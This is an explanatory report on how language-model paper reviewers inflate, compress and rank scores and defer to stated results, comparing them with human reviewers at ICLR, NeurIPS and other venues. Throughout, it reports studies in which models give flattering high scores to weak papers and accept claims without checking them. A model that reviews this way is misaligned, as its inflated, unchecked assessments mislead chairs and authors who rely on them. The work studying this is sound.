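# Leniency, score inflation and deference to stated results in language-model paper reviewers

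## How papers are scored and what counts as a lenient reviewer

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. The main venues in machine learning are conferences, which have grown very large. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 edition, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, according to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026). Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can produce text in the form of a review within minutes, so people have started to use them to review papers. An LLM reviewer is an LLM that someone has given a paper and asked for a review, usually with a score.

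The usual complaint about LLM reviewers is that they are too lenient. That can mean that their scores are too high, that their scores don't separate good papers from bad ones, or that they accept the reported results without questioning them. A reviewer can have any one of these faults without the others.

### The review process

ICLR is unusual in publishing the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which makes it convenient for research on reviewing. Each submission typically goes to three to five reviewers, who do not know the authors' names. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025), each reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors, then gives sub-scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, a confidence score, and an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 the overall rating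 had to be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. ICLR changed the options to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for 2026, so a one-point gap between a model's rating and the human ratings does not mean quite the same thing in the two periods.

The numbers have verbal meanings tied to acceptance. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reprint the form that another large conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), used in 2021. On that form, a 3 is a clear rejection, a 5 is marginally below the acceptance threshold, a 6 is marginally above it, and an 8 puts the paper in the top half of accepted papers. One extra point, from 5 to 6, therefore moves a paper's score across the acceptance threshold.

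Once the reviews are out, authors respond and reviewers may revise their scores. Most reviewers don't, but those who do usually raise them. Kargaran and colleagues found that the average ICLR rating rose from 4.78 to 5.15 in 2025, and from 4.86 to 5.14 the year before. An area chair, a senior researcher who handles a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and discussion and writes a meta-review with a recommendation. ICLR asks senior area chairs, who oversee the area chairs, to keep decisions consistent across them and to settle borderline papers in consultation with the program chairs, who run the conference. The average score matters a great deal, but no fixed formula turns it into a decision. In 2026 ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of the valid submissions.

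### What an LLM reviewer receives and returns

An LLM reviewer follows a much simpler version of this process. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known early design, built to grade papers from a system meant to carry out whole machine-learning projects. The reviewer was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It received the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and the raw text extracted from the paper's PDF, which included the numbers in the tables but not the plots. It returned the same five scores as on the human form, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a provisional accept or reject. In the fuller version, the model also saw an example review, revised its own draft over several rounds, and produced five reviews, which an LLM prompted to act as an area chair then combined.

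In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used a different setup and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. They instructed the model to scrutinise weaknesses as carefully as strengths. For comparison, they also gave it a reference paper for every possible rating, each of which had received exactly that rating from all its human reviewers. Reviews at these venues are public and may have been in the model's training data, so they began the prompt by asking whether the model had seen the paper or its reviews before, though its answer is weak evidence either way. The model produced a list of strengths, a list of weaknesses and a rating.

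The score from such a set-up depends on both the model and its instructions. It is also given before any rebuttal or discussion, while the human score it is compared with may come after both.

### Inflation, compression and ranking ability

For each paper i in a set, hᵢ is the human reference score, usually the average over the paper's reviewers, and mᵢ is the model's score. Their averages over all the papers are h̄ and m̄.

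Score inflation is the difference between the averages:

inflation = m̄ − h̄

Score compression is the use of a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers use. A common way to measure it is to fit a straight line that predicts the model's score from the human one and to look at its slope:

slope = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²

A slope of 1 means that the model's score rises by one point, on average, for each one-point rise in the human score, and a slope near 0 means that it barely rises.

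Ranking ability is how well the scores put papers in the same order as the reference, whatever their level or spread. The usual measure is the correlation:

correlation = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

This is the Pearson version, which measures how close the points lie to a rising straight line. Spearman's version applies the same formula to the papers' ranks. Both run from −1 to 1.

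An invented example with four papers and three models shows how the measures can give different results. The decimals could come from averaging several reviews by the same model.

| | Human | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Paper 2 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Paper 3 | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Paper 4 | 8 | 10 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
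| Inflation | | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slope | | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Model A has the worst inflation and is the least harmful of the three. It adds two points to everything, so a chair who knows this can subtract them and recover the human scores exactly. (In practice the scale stops at 10, so a model like this would run out of room on the best papers and start to compress them.)

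Model B ranks the papers almost correctly, but its scores for a clear reject and a clear accept differ by only 0.4 points. If the form allows only whole numbers, all four papers get a 7 and the ranking is lost. With an acceptance threshold of 6, two papers pass on the human scores, three on Model A's, and all four on Model B's.

Models B and C have the same average score and the same spread, so those two figures can't distinguish them. However, Model C gives the worst and best papers identical scores. Rescaling can in principle stretch Model B's scores back out, but it can't fix Model C's, because they carry little information about which paper is better.

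The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spreads (the model's standard deviation divided by the human one), so it can be low because of either a weak correlation or a narrow spread. Models B and C both have a spread about 8% as wide as the human one, and their slopes differ only because their correlations do. A model that gave the four papers 6, 3, 8 and 5 would show no inflation and have exactly the human spread, but its slope would be zero because its ordering is unrelated to the human one. A low slope is therefore evidence of compression only when the correlation is reasonably high or the spread itself is visibly narrow.

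### Deference to stated results

None of these numbers measures whether the reviewer checked anything. ICLR's guide for 2026 reviewers lists four questions to answer before making a recommendation. One is "Does the paper support the claims?", which includes determining whether the results are correct and scientifically rigorous. Deference to stated results means skipping this check and accepting the claims as written, without comparing them with the paper's own methods, tables and figures. A reviewer who does this leaves the paper's soundness unexamined, meaning whether its methods support its results, its results support its conclusions, and its conclusions support the findings it claims.

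Suppose a paper claims to beat an older method on all five datasets, but its own table shows a loss on one. A harsh reviewer might give it a 3 for lack of novelty and repeat the five wins as fact in the summary. A generous reviewer might notice the loss, ask for a corrected abstract, and still give an 8 because four wins out of five are worth publishing. Only the harsh reviewer deferred to the paper's claim, so treating a high score as a sign of deference would identify the wrong reviewer.

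A good correlation is also not proof that the reviewer checked the paper. Clear writing and a large number of experiments probably correlate somewhat with quality, so a reviewer could rank papers fairly well on those cues without reading a table. The soundness sub-score isn't proof either, because the reviewer can fill it in without checking anything.

Testing for deference requires changing the paper. A counterfactual edit is a small, controlled change made to see whether the review changes in response. If the edits insert errors, experimenters can also compute a detection rate, the share of those errors that a review correctly identifies. Unlike the three measures above, the detection rate does not depend on human scores, because the experimenters know where the errors are.

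### Human scores as a yardstick

Inflation, slope and correlation all use the human score as the target, but human scores are noisy. The best evidence of this noise comes from two experiments in which NeurIPS had the same papers reviewed twice.

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or about 26%. The average scores from the two committees correlated at 0.55.

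The 2021 chairs repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 882 papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found similar results. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The correlation between average scores was 0.575 for the initial reviews and 0.586 after discussion, so discussion did little to increase agreement between the committees.

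Some of this disagreement is mild, because many papers were borderline. The 23.0% falls to 16.0% if we count as consistent the cases where a chair had noted that the decision could go the other way. Some authors also put more effort into answering reviews for the copy with better scores, which may have pushed the copies' outcomes apart. But in 24 cases, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

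Suppose each committee's average score is the paper's shared quality plus independent noise of the same size. The correlation of 0.575 between committees then means that shared quality accounts for 57.5% of the variance in either committee's scores. A model that reported shared quality perfectly would correlate with one committee at only √0.575, or about 0.76, with a slope of about 0.58. A second human committee would have the same slope and a correlation of 0.575. A model with a correlation near 0.6 therefore does roughly as well as a second committee, and a slope of 1 is the wrong target.

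The same noise in committee scores can look like leniency towards weak papers. If the average score is 5, papers that one committee scored 3 would average about 3.85 from a second committee, and papers scored 8 would average about 6.7. The low scores rise without any leniency, because some of those papers were just unlucky in their reviewers. Evidence that a model is too lenient towards the papers people rated lowest therefore has to show a larger rise than noise alone would produce.

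Human reviewers also differ in leniency. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality, an offset for the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper, and estimated the variances at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. With the offset removed, about half of the variance is personal opinion. The offset has a standard deviation of about half a point, so a model with an inflation of 2 points would be about four standard deviations more generous than the typical reviewer of 2014.

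Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers by their number of references. They found no significant correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citations seven years later (0.05), and a weak one for the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, but this is some reason to trust human scores more for spotting weak papers than for ranking strong ones.

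Human reviewers do not always check the claims either. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, a reviewer could be "fairly confident" in an assessment while stating that "Math/other details were not carefully checked". ICLR does not require reviewers to read appendices. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked chairs why the committees had differed. One recurring reason was that one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other had missed.

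Measured inflation also depends on whether a study uses human scores from before or after the rebuttal. OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's reviews, displays only the final version of each review. In 2025, human scores rose by 0.37 points on average between the first reading and the final version, so a study that compares a model's first-reading scores with those final scores understates inflation by about that much. The 2026 scores are an exception because ICLR reset them all to their pre-rebuttal values after reviewers' identities leaked.

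The human scores may also no longer be purely human. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of reviews at a 2025 AI conference were likely AI-generated. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) describes an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that randomly assigned reviewers to a ban on LLMs or to limited permission. Of the surveyed reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway. Paper scores were almost the same in both groups, which is mildly reassuring, but widespread rule-breaking in both would tend to hide an effect. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses a model must also file the assessment they wrote on their own. Those assessments would be a better basis for comparison, but authors will not see them, and ICLR mentions only senior area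 chairs and program chairs as possible readers.

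## The same ICLR submissions scored by models and by people

The most direct way to measure score inflation is to have models score papers that people have already scored. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, did this with 50 randomly sampled submissions to ICLR 2026, 21 of which were accepted. The sample is small, but the data are cleaner than usual. OpenReview normally displays a paper's latest version, which may have been improved in response to reviews, so a model may score a better paper than the reviewers did. Fichtl and colleagues collected the submissions before the revised versions appeared. The main model, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, could not have seen the human reviews in training because they were written later. ICLR also reset its 2026 scores to their pre-rebuttal values, so the human scores should be first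 impressions, like the models'.

The other two models were Llama 4 Scout from Meta and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking from Alibaba. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Each model received ICLR's reviewer guidelines and the paper, with a cap on the number of figures. It had no web access and filled in the review form one field at a time, with its earlier answers in view.

| | Average score | 21 accepted papers | 29 rejected papers | Gap | Correlation with human average |
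|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

(Llama's overall average can't be 7.9 if both of its group averages are 8 or more, so one of those figures must be slightly off. Nothing below depends on it.)

GPT-5 inflated scores by 2.5 points and the other two models by about 3.6. All three gave the rejected papers a higher average score than the human reviewers gave the accepted ones.

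Apart from that, the models have little in common. Llama's figures are consistent with a score of 8 for all but about three of the 50 papers. With so little variation, its correlation of −0.01 depends on a few papers and is less informative than the fact that Llama hardly used the scale. Qwen did only slightly better. Both resemble Model C in the earlier example, whose scores rescaling could not fix.

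GPT-5's scores are more useful than they look, because there is no sign here that GPT-5 ranked the papers worse than a second group of people would have. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human average (0.60 by ranks), slightly higher than the 0.575 between two human committees at NeurIPS 2021. With only 50 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.77, and ICLR's reviewers may be more or less noisy than those at NeurIPS.

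Fichtl and colleagues point out that GPT-5 reproduces roughly half of the human score gap between accepted and rejected papers, which is about what a competent outside reviewer should produce. The human gap is inflated because the chairs based their decisions partly on the same scores. A paper with generous reviewers is more likely to be accepted, and their generosity then widens the gap. A second committee's scores wouldn't have this effect. If they had the same spread as the first committee's and correlated with them at 0.575, the expected gap would be 0.575 times the human gap of 1.53, or 0.88 points. GPT-5's was 0.87. So close a match is partly coincidence, because chairs also weigh things that the scores miss, and a real second committee would probably show a somewhat larger gap.

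Fichtl and colleagues give standard deviations of 1.9 for the human scores, 1.0 for GPT-5, 0.8 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. The human figure seems to describe individual reviews, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much the models compressed the scale. Averaging each paper's reviews reduces the human spread to about 1.25, judging by the figures for the accepted and rejected groups. GPT-5's spread is about 80% of that, and the slope of its scores against the human average is about 0.5, compared with 0.58 for a hypothetical second committee. GPT-5 therefore inflated the scores a lot but compressed their spread only a little. A chair who knew about the 2.5-point inflation could subtract it and get usable scores, at least for this model with this prompt.

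GPT-5 gave high scores even though its reviews raised a median of 36 concerns each, against 11 for human reviews, and covered 46% of the human concerns that a later model, GPT-5.5, had classed as essential. Praise such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews, compared with 21 for Qwen, 16 for GPT-5, and 44 of the 192 human reviews.

A review can also look good while its score is useless. When Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the quality of the reviews, it gave Qwen's an average of 5.8 out of 7 and the human ones 3.5, even though Qwen's scores barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. (It gave its own reviews 6.7, which is a reason not to lean on this judge too heavily.)

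### Weak papers and unlucky reviewers

In the larger experiments, inflation was worst on the weakest papers. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers, 991 from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. The model's scores averaged 6.86 and the human reviewers' 5.70, an inflation of 1.16 points. That is less than half of GPT-5's inflation on the ICLR 2026 sample, though the model, prompt and mix of papers all differ.

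The gap depended on how highly people rated the paper. On average, GPT-5-mini scored 2.48 points higher than the human reviewers on ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, and 0.34 points lower on papers with a human average of 7.5. About two thirds of the papers in the second group still received a higher score from the model than from people. ICLR had no score between 6 and 8 that year, so the model's score for these papers was either half a point above the human average or at least a point and a half below it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model overestimates weak papers and is better calibrated on strong ones.

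Part of this pattern is a selection effect, which noise in the first scores produces even when the second reviewer is fair. Suppose 100 papers deserve a 4 and another 100 deserve a 6, and luck with reviewers moves each paper's human average up or down by one point with equal probability. About 50 papers end up at 3, 100 at 5 and 50 at 7. If a fair reviewer then scores them all again, the papers that got a 3 average 4, because they all deserve a 4, and the papers that got a 7 average 6. On a chart sorted by the first scores, the fair reviewer seems lenient towards the lowest-scored papers and harsh on the highest-scored.

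The effect comes from sorting papers by the same noisy scores that we then use for comparison. For two equally noisy committees whose scores correlate at r, the expected second score is

second score = overall average + r × (first score − overall average)

With the 0.575 from NeurIPS 2021 and the overall human average of 5.70, we can estimate how much of GPT-5-mini's pattern this explains.

| Expected or actual average | Papers with a human average of 3.5 | Papers with a human average of 7.5 |
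|---|---|---|
| Fair second committee | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| The same committee, but 1.16 points more generous to every paper | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.0 | 7.2 |

At the low end, about 0.9 of the 2.48 points is due to chance, about 1.2 to general inflation, and about 0.4 to extra generosity towards weak papers. At the high end, GPT-5-mini scored about 0.7 points lower than a uniformly generous committee would have. So GPT-5-mini does compress its scores, but about 60% of the difference between the two ends would have appeared with a fair human committee too. These numbers are rough because the noise level comes from another conference and year, and because the overall averages cover both venues while the two groups come from ICLR alone.

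Zhu and colleagues calculate that if a score of 5 were enough for acceptance, GPT-5-mini would have accepted 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers, or 95.8%. They chose 5 because at least 95% of the accepted posters (the ordinary category of accepted paper) had a human average above it. But 5 nominally means slightly below the acceptance threshold, and people also give plenty of rejected papers a 5 or more. GPT-5-mini gave 5 or more to 294 of the 300 accepted posters, or 98%, so a cutoff of 5 on its scores barely separates accepted posters from rejected papers. The model did somewhat better at the top of the scale. It gave 62 of the 91 papers that ICLR had marked as its top 5% a score above 6.5, which on that year's scale means at least an 8.

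The scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried three versions on the ICLR papers. Without reference papers to calibrate against, GPT-5-mini gave 66% of the submissions an 8, and its average score was about 7.3. With the reference papers and a request to be critical, it gave 50% an 8 and averaged about 6.8. When the prompt told it to act as the most critical member of a top program committee and assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed, only 7% got an 8 and the average fell to about 5.8, close to the human level. But 73% of the papers now got a 6, so the new prompt mostly moved the cluster of scores from 8 to 6.

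### Twelve models on 898 papers

GPT-5-mini's 1.16 points thus applies only to one model with one prompt. A follow-up by an overlapping group, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of model matters. The group gave 12 models the same instructions and 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025.

Llama-3.3-70B scored papers furthest above the human average, by 1.50 points on ICLR 2023, 1.81 on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 on NeurIPS 2022. Two Qwen models and three of Google's Gemini Flash models also scored papers higher than people did in every research field of ICLR 2023. At the other end, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored papers 0.45 and 0.54 points below the human average on the two ICLR sets. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell in between, scoring higher than people in some fields and lower in others.

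Leniency may have faded in newer OpenAI models, but the lenient group includes Qwen3.5-9B from March 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from May 2026, both about as new as GPT-5.4. Size might matter, since most of the lenient models are small or built for speed, but GPT-5.4-mini scored papers below the human average at all three venues.

The sample also lowers all of these gaps. Li and colleagues balanced their ICLR 2025 papers across rejections, posters, spotlights and oral presentations, so about three quarters of the sample are accepted papers, while the conference accepted less than a third of its submissions. The selection effect now runs in the other direction, because a sample with so many spotlights and orals also includes many papers that were lucky with their reviewers. If its human average were one point above that of all submissions, a fair second committee would score the sample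 about 0.4 points lower than the first one did. This effect could explain most of GPT-5.4's 0.54-point shortfall, and Llama's 1.81-point excess probably understates its leniency.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* states in its abstract that models overrate weaker submissions in particular, but Li and colleagues report the gaps by model, venue and research field, not by submission quality. Other figures in the paper support the claim indirectly, at least for the generous models. Llama-3.3-70B gave 97.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers an 8 or more. About a quarter of the sample were rejected papers, so at least nine in ten of those must have scored 8 or higher. Qwen3.5-9B gave an 8 or more to 90.6% of the papers and Gemini 3 Flash to 86.7%. GPT-5.4-mini compressed the scale just as badly by being too strict, giving no paper in that set an 8 although around half of them were spotlights or orals.

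Both studies used GPT-5-mini to score papers, including some from ICLR 2023. In Zhu and colleagues' study, it gave an 8 to 50% of the ICLR papers, using a prompt that demanded rigour and provided reference papers. In Li and colleagues' study, it gave an 8 or more to only 21%, using a prompt that asked for strengths and weaknesses under six headings, such as novelty and clarity. The samples differ, but such a large gap between two sensible-looking prompts suggests that a claim like "GPT-5-mini inflates scores by a point" doesn't mean much unless the prompt is specified.

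The two studies also disagree about research fields. Zhu and colleagues found relatively large positive gaps on theory and optimisation papers at ICLR 2023, and suggested that subtle proofs are hard for a model to verify. In the newer study, the same two fields had some of the smallest positive gaps at the same conference across the 12 models. An explanation based on either result alone could therefore be misleading. The only pattern nearly all the models shared was higher confidence than human reviewers, in most cases by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and this included some models that gave low scores.

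### Sorting papers by a review that does not count

The remedy for the selection effect is to group papers by the score from one review and compare scores from the others. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) pick one human review of each paper at random and use its score to place the paper in a quality group. They then compare the average scores of the remaining human reviews with those of the model's reviews.

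This works because the held-out reviewer's severity affects only the sorting. A paper may land in the lowest group because it drew a harsh held-out reviewer, but that doesn't affect its other scores. The remaining human reviewers and the model should both score such papers higher than the held-out reviewer did, and by the same amount if they are equally fair. Any difference between the two must come from how they score.

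Sharma and colleagues applied this to reviews written entirely by GPT-4o. They used the prompt from *The AI Scientist*, added each conference's own guidelines, and didn't tell the model to be lenient or harsh. On a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, the model's ratings fell almost entirely between 6 and 7 in every quality group and hardly changed from the worst group to the best, while the human averages rose clearly. The model scored papers higher than the human reviewers did across the groups, with the largest difference on the weakest papers. (The top group contained a single paper, so its result is uninformative.) Bad luck with reviewers therefore can't explain GPT-4o's flat scores, or its high scores for papers that people would reject.

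GPT-4o's inflation averaged 1.62 points on ICLR 2025 papers written without detectable LLM help, and 0.71 on accepted papers alone. The selection effect contributes to that drop, since this comparison uses the same human reviews that got the papers accepted. But even without that effect, a reviewer who gives everything a 6 or a 7 would be closest to the human scores on accepted papers.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and later models' scores may not be as flat. Sharma and colleagues did not use GPT-5 because it had probably seen the original reviews in training. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this problem by using newer papers, and found that GPT-5's scores rose with the human ones. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, both from 2025, gave scores as flat as GPT-4o's or flatter. Flat scores are therefore common among LLM reviewers, but not universal.

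### People who review with an LLM's help

Most of *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* concerns real reviews, written by people who may or may not have used a model. The data cover more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. The study estimates what fraction of each text came from a model by comparing its words with the word frequencies typical of human and LLM writing, and it counts a text as LLM-assisted if the estimate is above 15%. By that measure, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers at the latest ICLR in the data were LLM-assisted.

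The method can't distinguish a reviewer who let a model decide the score from one who used a model to polish a paragraph. Its LLM vocabulary comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may also miss text from other models.

In an earlier analysis, *The AI Review Lottery* (2025), Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted and found that these often gave higher scores, as Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*. According to Zhu and colleagues, AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than other reviews of the same papers, and receiving one raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

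Sharma and colleagues find a somewhat larger difference. Among 10,945 ICLR papers that had received both LLM-assisted and other reviews, scores in the LLM-assisted reviews were on average 0.24 points higher for papers written without detected LLM help and 0.34 points higher for LLM-assisted papers. They also sorted the papers by the score in a held-out review. Papers that got a 3 or less in that review received about 0.4 to 0.5 points more from LLM-assisted reviewers than from the rest, while the difference for medium and strong papers was close to zero.

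Reviewers who had LLM help scored papers about a quarter of a point higher than their colleagues did, while GPT-4o on its own scored them more than a point and a half higher. The reviewers may have corrected most of the model's leniency. They could also have settled on a score before opening the model and used it only to write up their opinion, in which case there was no leniency to correct. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and Sharma and colleagues call for user studies.

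It also can't show that the model caused the remaining quarter of a point. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Someone who has skimmed a paper may be more likely both to use a model and to choose a safe middling score. The ratings are also the final ones, recorded after the rebuttal and discussion, though most reviewers don't change theirs.

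LLM-assisted reviews also agreed with the final decision slightly less often than other reviews did (73.8% compared with 77.7%, counting a score above 5 as a vote to accept). Where the held-out reviewer had given the paper a 5, 91.6% of the LLM-assisted reviews that disagreed with the outcome had favoured a paper that the conference rejected. Comparing reviews with the final decision favours whichever reviews the chairs trusted more, so it isn't an independent test of quality, but the direction of the errors fits the leniency in the scores.

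### Whether models favour papers written with a model

Earlier studies found that LLMs tend to prefer text written by LLMs. If models used for reviewing shared this preference, authors could get higher scores by having a model write their papers. At first glance, the average ICLR scores seem to show this preference.

| | Paper without detected LLM help | LLM-assisted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Review without detected LLM help | 5.12 | 4.15 |
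| LLM-assisted review | 5.37 | 4.78 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.63 |

An LLM-assisted review adds 0.25 points to the score of an ordinary paper and 0.63 to that of an LLM-assisted one, so LLM-assisted reviews appear to be 0.38 points more lenient toward LLM-assisted papers. The estimate is still 0.38 after adjusting for differences between research fields, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.53.

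The extra leniency mostly disappears when Sharma and colleagues compare reviews of the same paper. The difference between the two figures given above, 0.24 and 0.34, is only 0.10, which is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Among accepted papers, they find no significant extra leniency.

Their explanation is that LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average, and LLM-assisted reviews are more lenient toward all weak papers, LLM-assisted or not. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest quality group and 2.2% of the highest, so they benefit disproportionately from this leniency.

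Separate regressions within each quality group still found about half a point of extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers in the middle groups, where the held-out reviewer had given a 5 or a 6. The selection effect could account for this too. A single review is a noisy way to sort papers, and an LLM-assisted paper that got a 5 is more likely than others to be a weak paper with a lucky review, so the papers in one group are not really of equal quality. Comparing reviews of the same paper avoids most of that problem, and in the middle groups it gave differences of 0.08 and −0.09, neither of them significant. There is therefore no good evidence of favouritism here, but those groups contained only 66 and 65 LLM-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest preference.

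In its fully generated reviews, GPT-4o scored LLM-assisted ICLR papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did and other papers 1.62 points higher, a significant difference of 0.63. Most or all of this apparent favouritism is probably an artefact, because GPT-4o's scores were nearly constant while human reviewers scored the LLM-assisted papers about a point lower than the others (4.15 against 5.12). A reviewer who gave every paper a 6.5 without reading any of them would appear to favour LLM-assisted papers by nearly a full point. Among accepted papers, where the quality difference largely disappears, the favouritism disappeared too, with GPT-4o scoring LLM-assisted papers 0.67 points above human reviewers and other papers 0.71 above. At NeurIPS and ICML, where most of the public papers are accepted ones, the differences between the two groups were about 0.02 points on shorter scales.

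### Chairs' summaries

Area chairs also use models. Up to 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 were LLM-assisted, according to the same word-frequency method. This is less surprising than the figure for reviews, because much of a meta-review summarizes what others have written.

Given the same average score, the same disagreement between reviewers and the same research field, Sharma and colleagues find that a paper with an LLM-assisted meta-review was more likely to be accepted. The odds were about 24% higher, which would turn a 50% chance into 55%. (The confidence interval they report looks too narrow for about 19,000 papers, so the size of the effect is less certain than it appears.)

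GPT-4o was much harsher than the chairs when Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to write the meta-reviews. It recommended accepting 44 of the papers (19.1%), while ICLR had accepted 107 (46.5%). All 44 were among the accepted papers, so it recommended the clear cases and rejected the borderline ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it took the labels on the scale literally. An 8 is labelled "accept", but in practice reviewers treat it as the score for a very good paper.

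The same model was therefore lenient when it scored papers and strict when it decided whether to accept them, which is evidence against the idea that LLMs are simply too nice. Chairs with LLM help accepted more papers, so they were not simply copying the model's verdicts, which would have led them to accept fewer. They may use a model mainly for acceptances, where the meta-review is an easy summary, and write rejections themselves because those need an argument. Alternatively, lenient chairs may be more inclined to use LLMs.

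### Outside machine learning

All of these results come from a few machine-learning conferences that publish their scores. Journals in other fields usually don't use numerical scores, so most comparisons there use recommendations. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* reports that human reviewers initially recommended rejecting 73% of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. ChatGPT mostly asked for major revisions and Gemini for minor ones. The leniency is not universal in medicine either. On 40 cardiology manuscripts, *AI as a peer reviewer* reports that 41% of the model's reviews recommended rejection, compared with 36% of the human ones.

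In the broadest check, published in *New Biotechnology*, Li, Zhao and Sun tested GPT-5, Qwen-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 763 preprints, 398 of which had open peer reviews for comparison. All three models wrote substantive and well-organised comments, especially on experimental design and statistics, but were more lenient overall than the human reviewers.

They also scored 12 grant proposals on a scale from 1 to 4. The human average was 2.5, and the models' scores clustered between 3.2 and 3.8. That is an inflation of about 23% to 43% of the scale, compared with 25% for GPT-5 on ICLR submissions (2.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10). The clustering also looks similar to that in the ICLR scores, although 12 proposals are too few to show whether the models' scores separate good proposals from bad. The proposals were the authors' own, and three were resubmissions, so they are not a random sample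 of grant applications.

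## Studies in which the model was the stricter reviewer

Not every model or set-up produced the high scores seen in the ICLR comparisons. In several studies, at least one model scored papers lower than people did, rejected papers that people had accepted, or was much harsher than other models given the same prompt. Low scores can be as uninformative as high ones, so it still matters whether the model gave better papers higher scores.

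### One prompt, three averages

Agents4Science was an online conference in October 2025 for papers on which AI systems had done most of the work, and LLMs also reviewed the submissions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the conference's organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describes three reviewers built on OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three received the same instructions and scored 253 papers on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.23.

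The organisers had tuned the prompt on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025 to raise the correlation between the models' scores and the human ones. Correlation ignores the level of the scores, so this tuning can improve a model's ranking of papers without changing its leniency. That may be why a gap of almost two points remained between GPT-5 and Gemini. The models agreed moderately about which papers were better, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.48 between their scores, but they agreed very little about how good the papers were.

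It is harder to say which model was right. Human experts, who did not see the LLM reviews, scored only the 79 papers whose average score from the three models was at least 4.0. On those papers, the average absolute difference from the expert's score was 0.91 points for GPT-5, 1.09 for Claude and 2.73 for Gemini.

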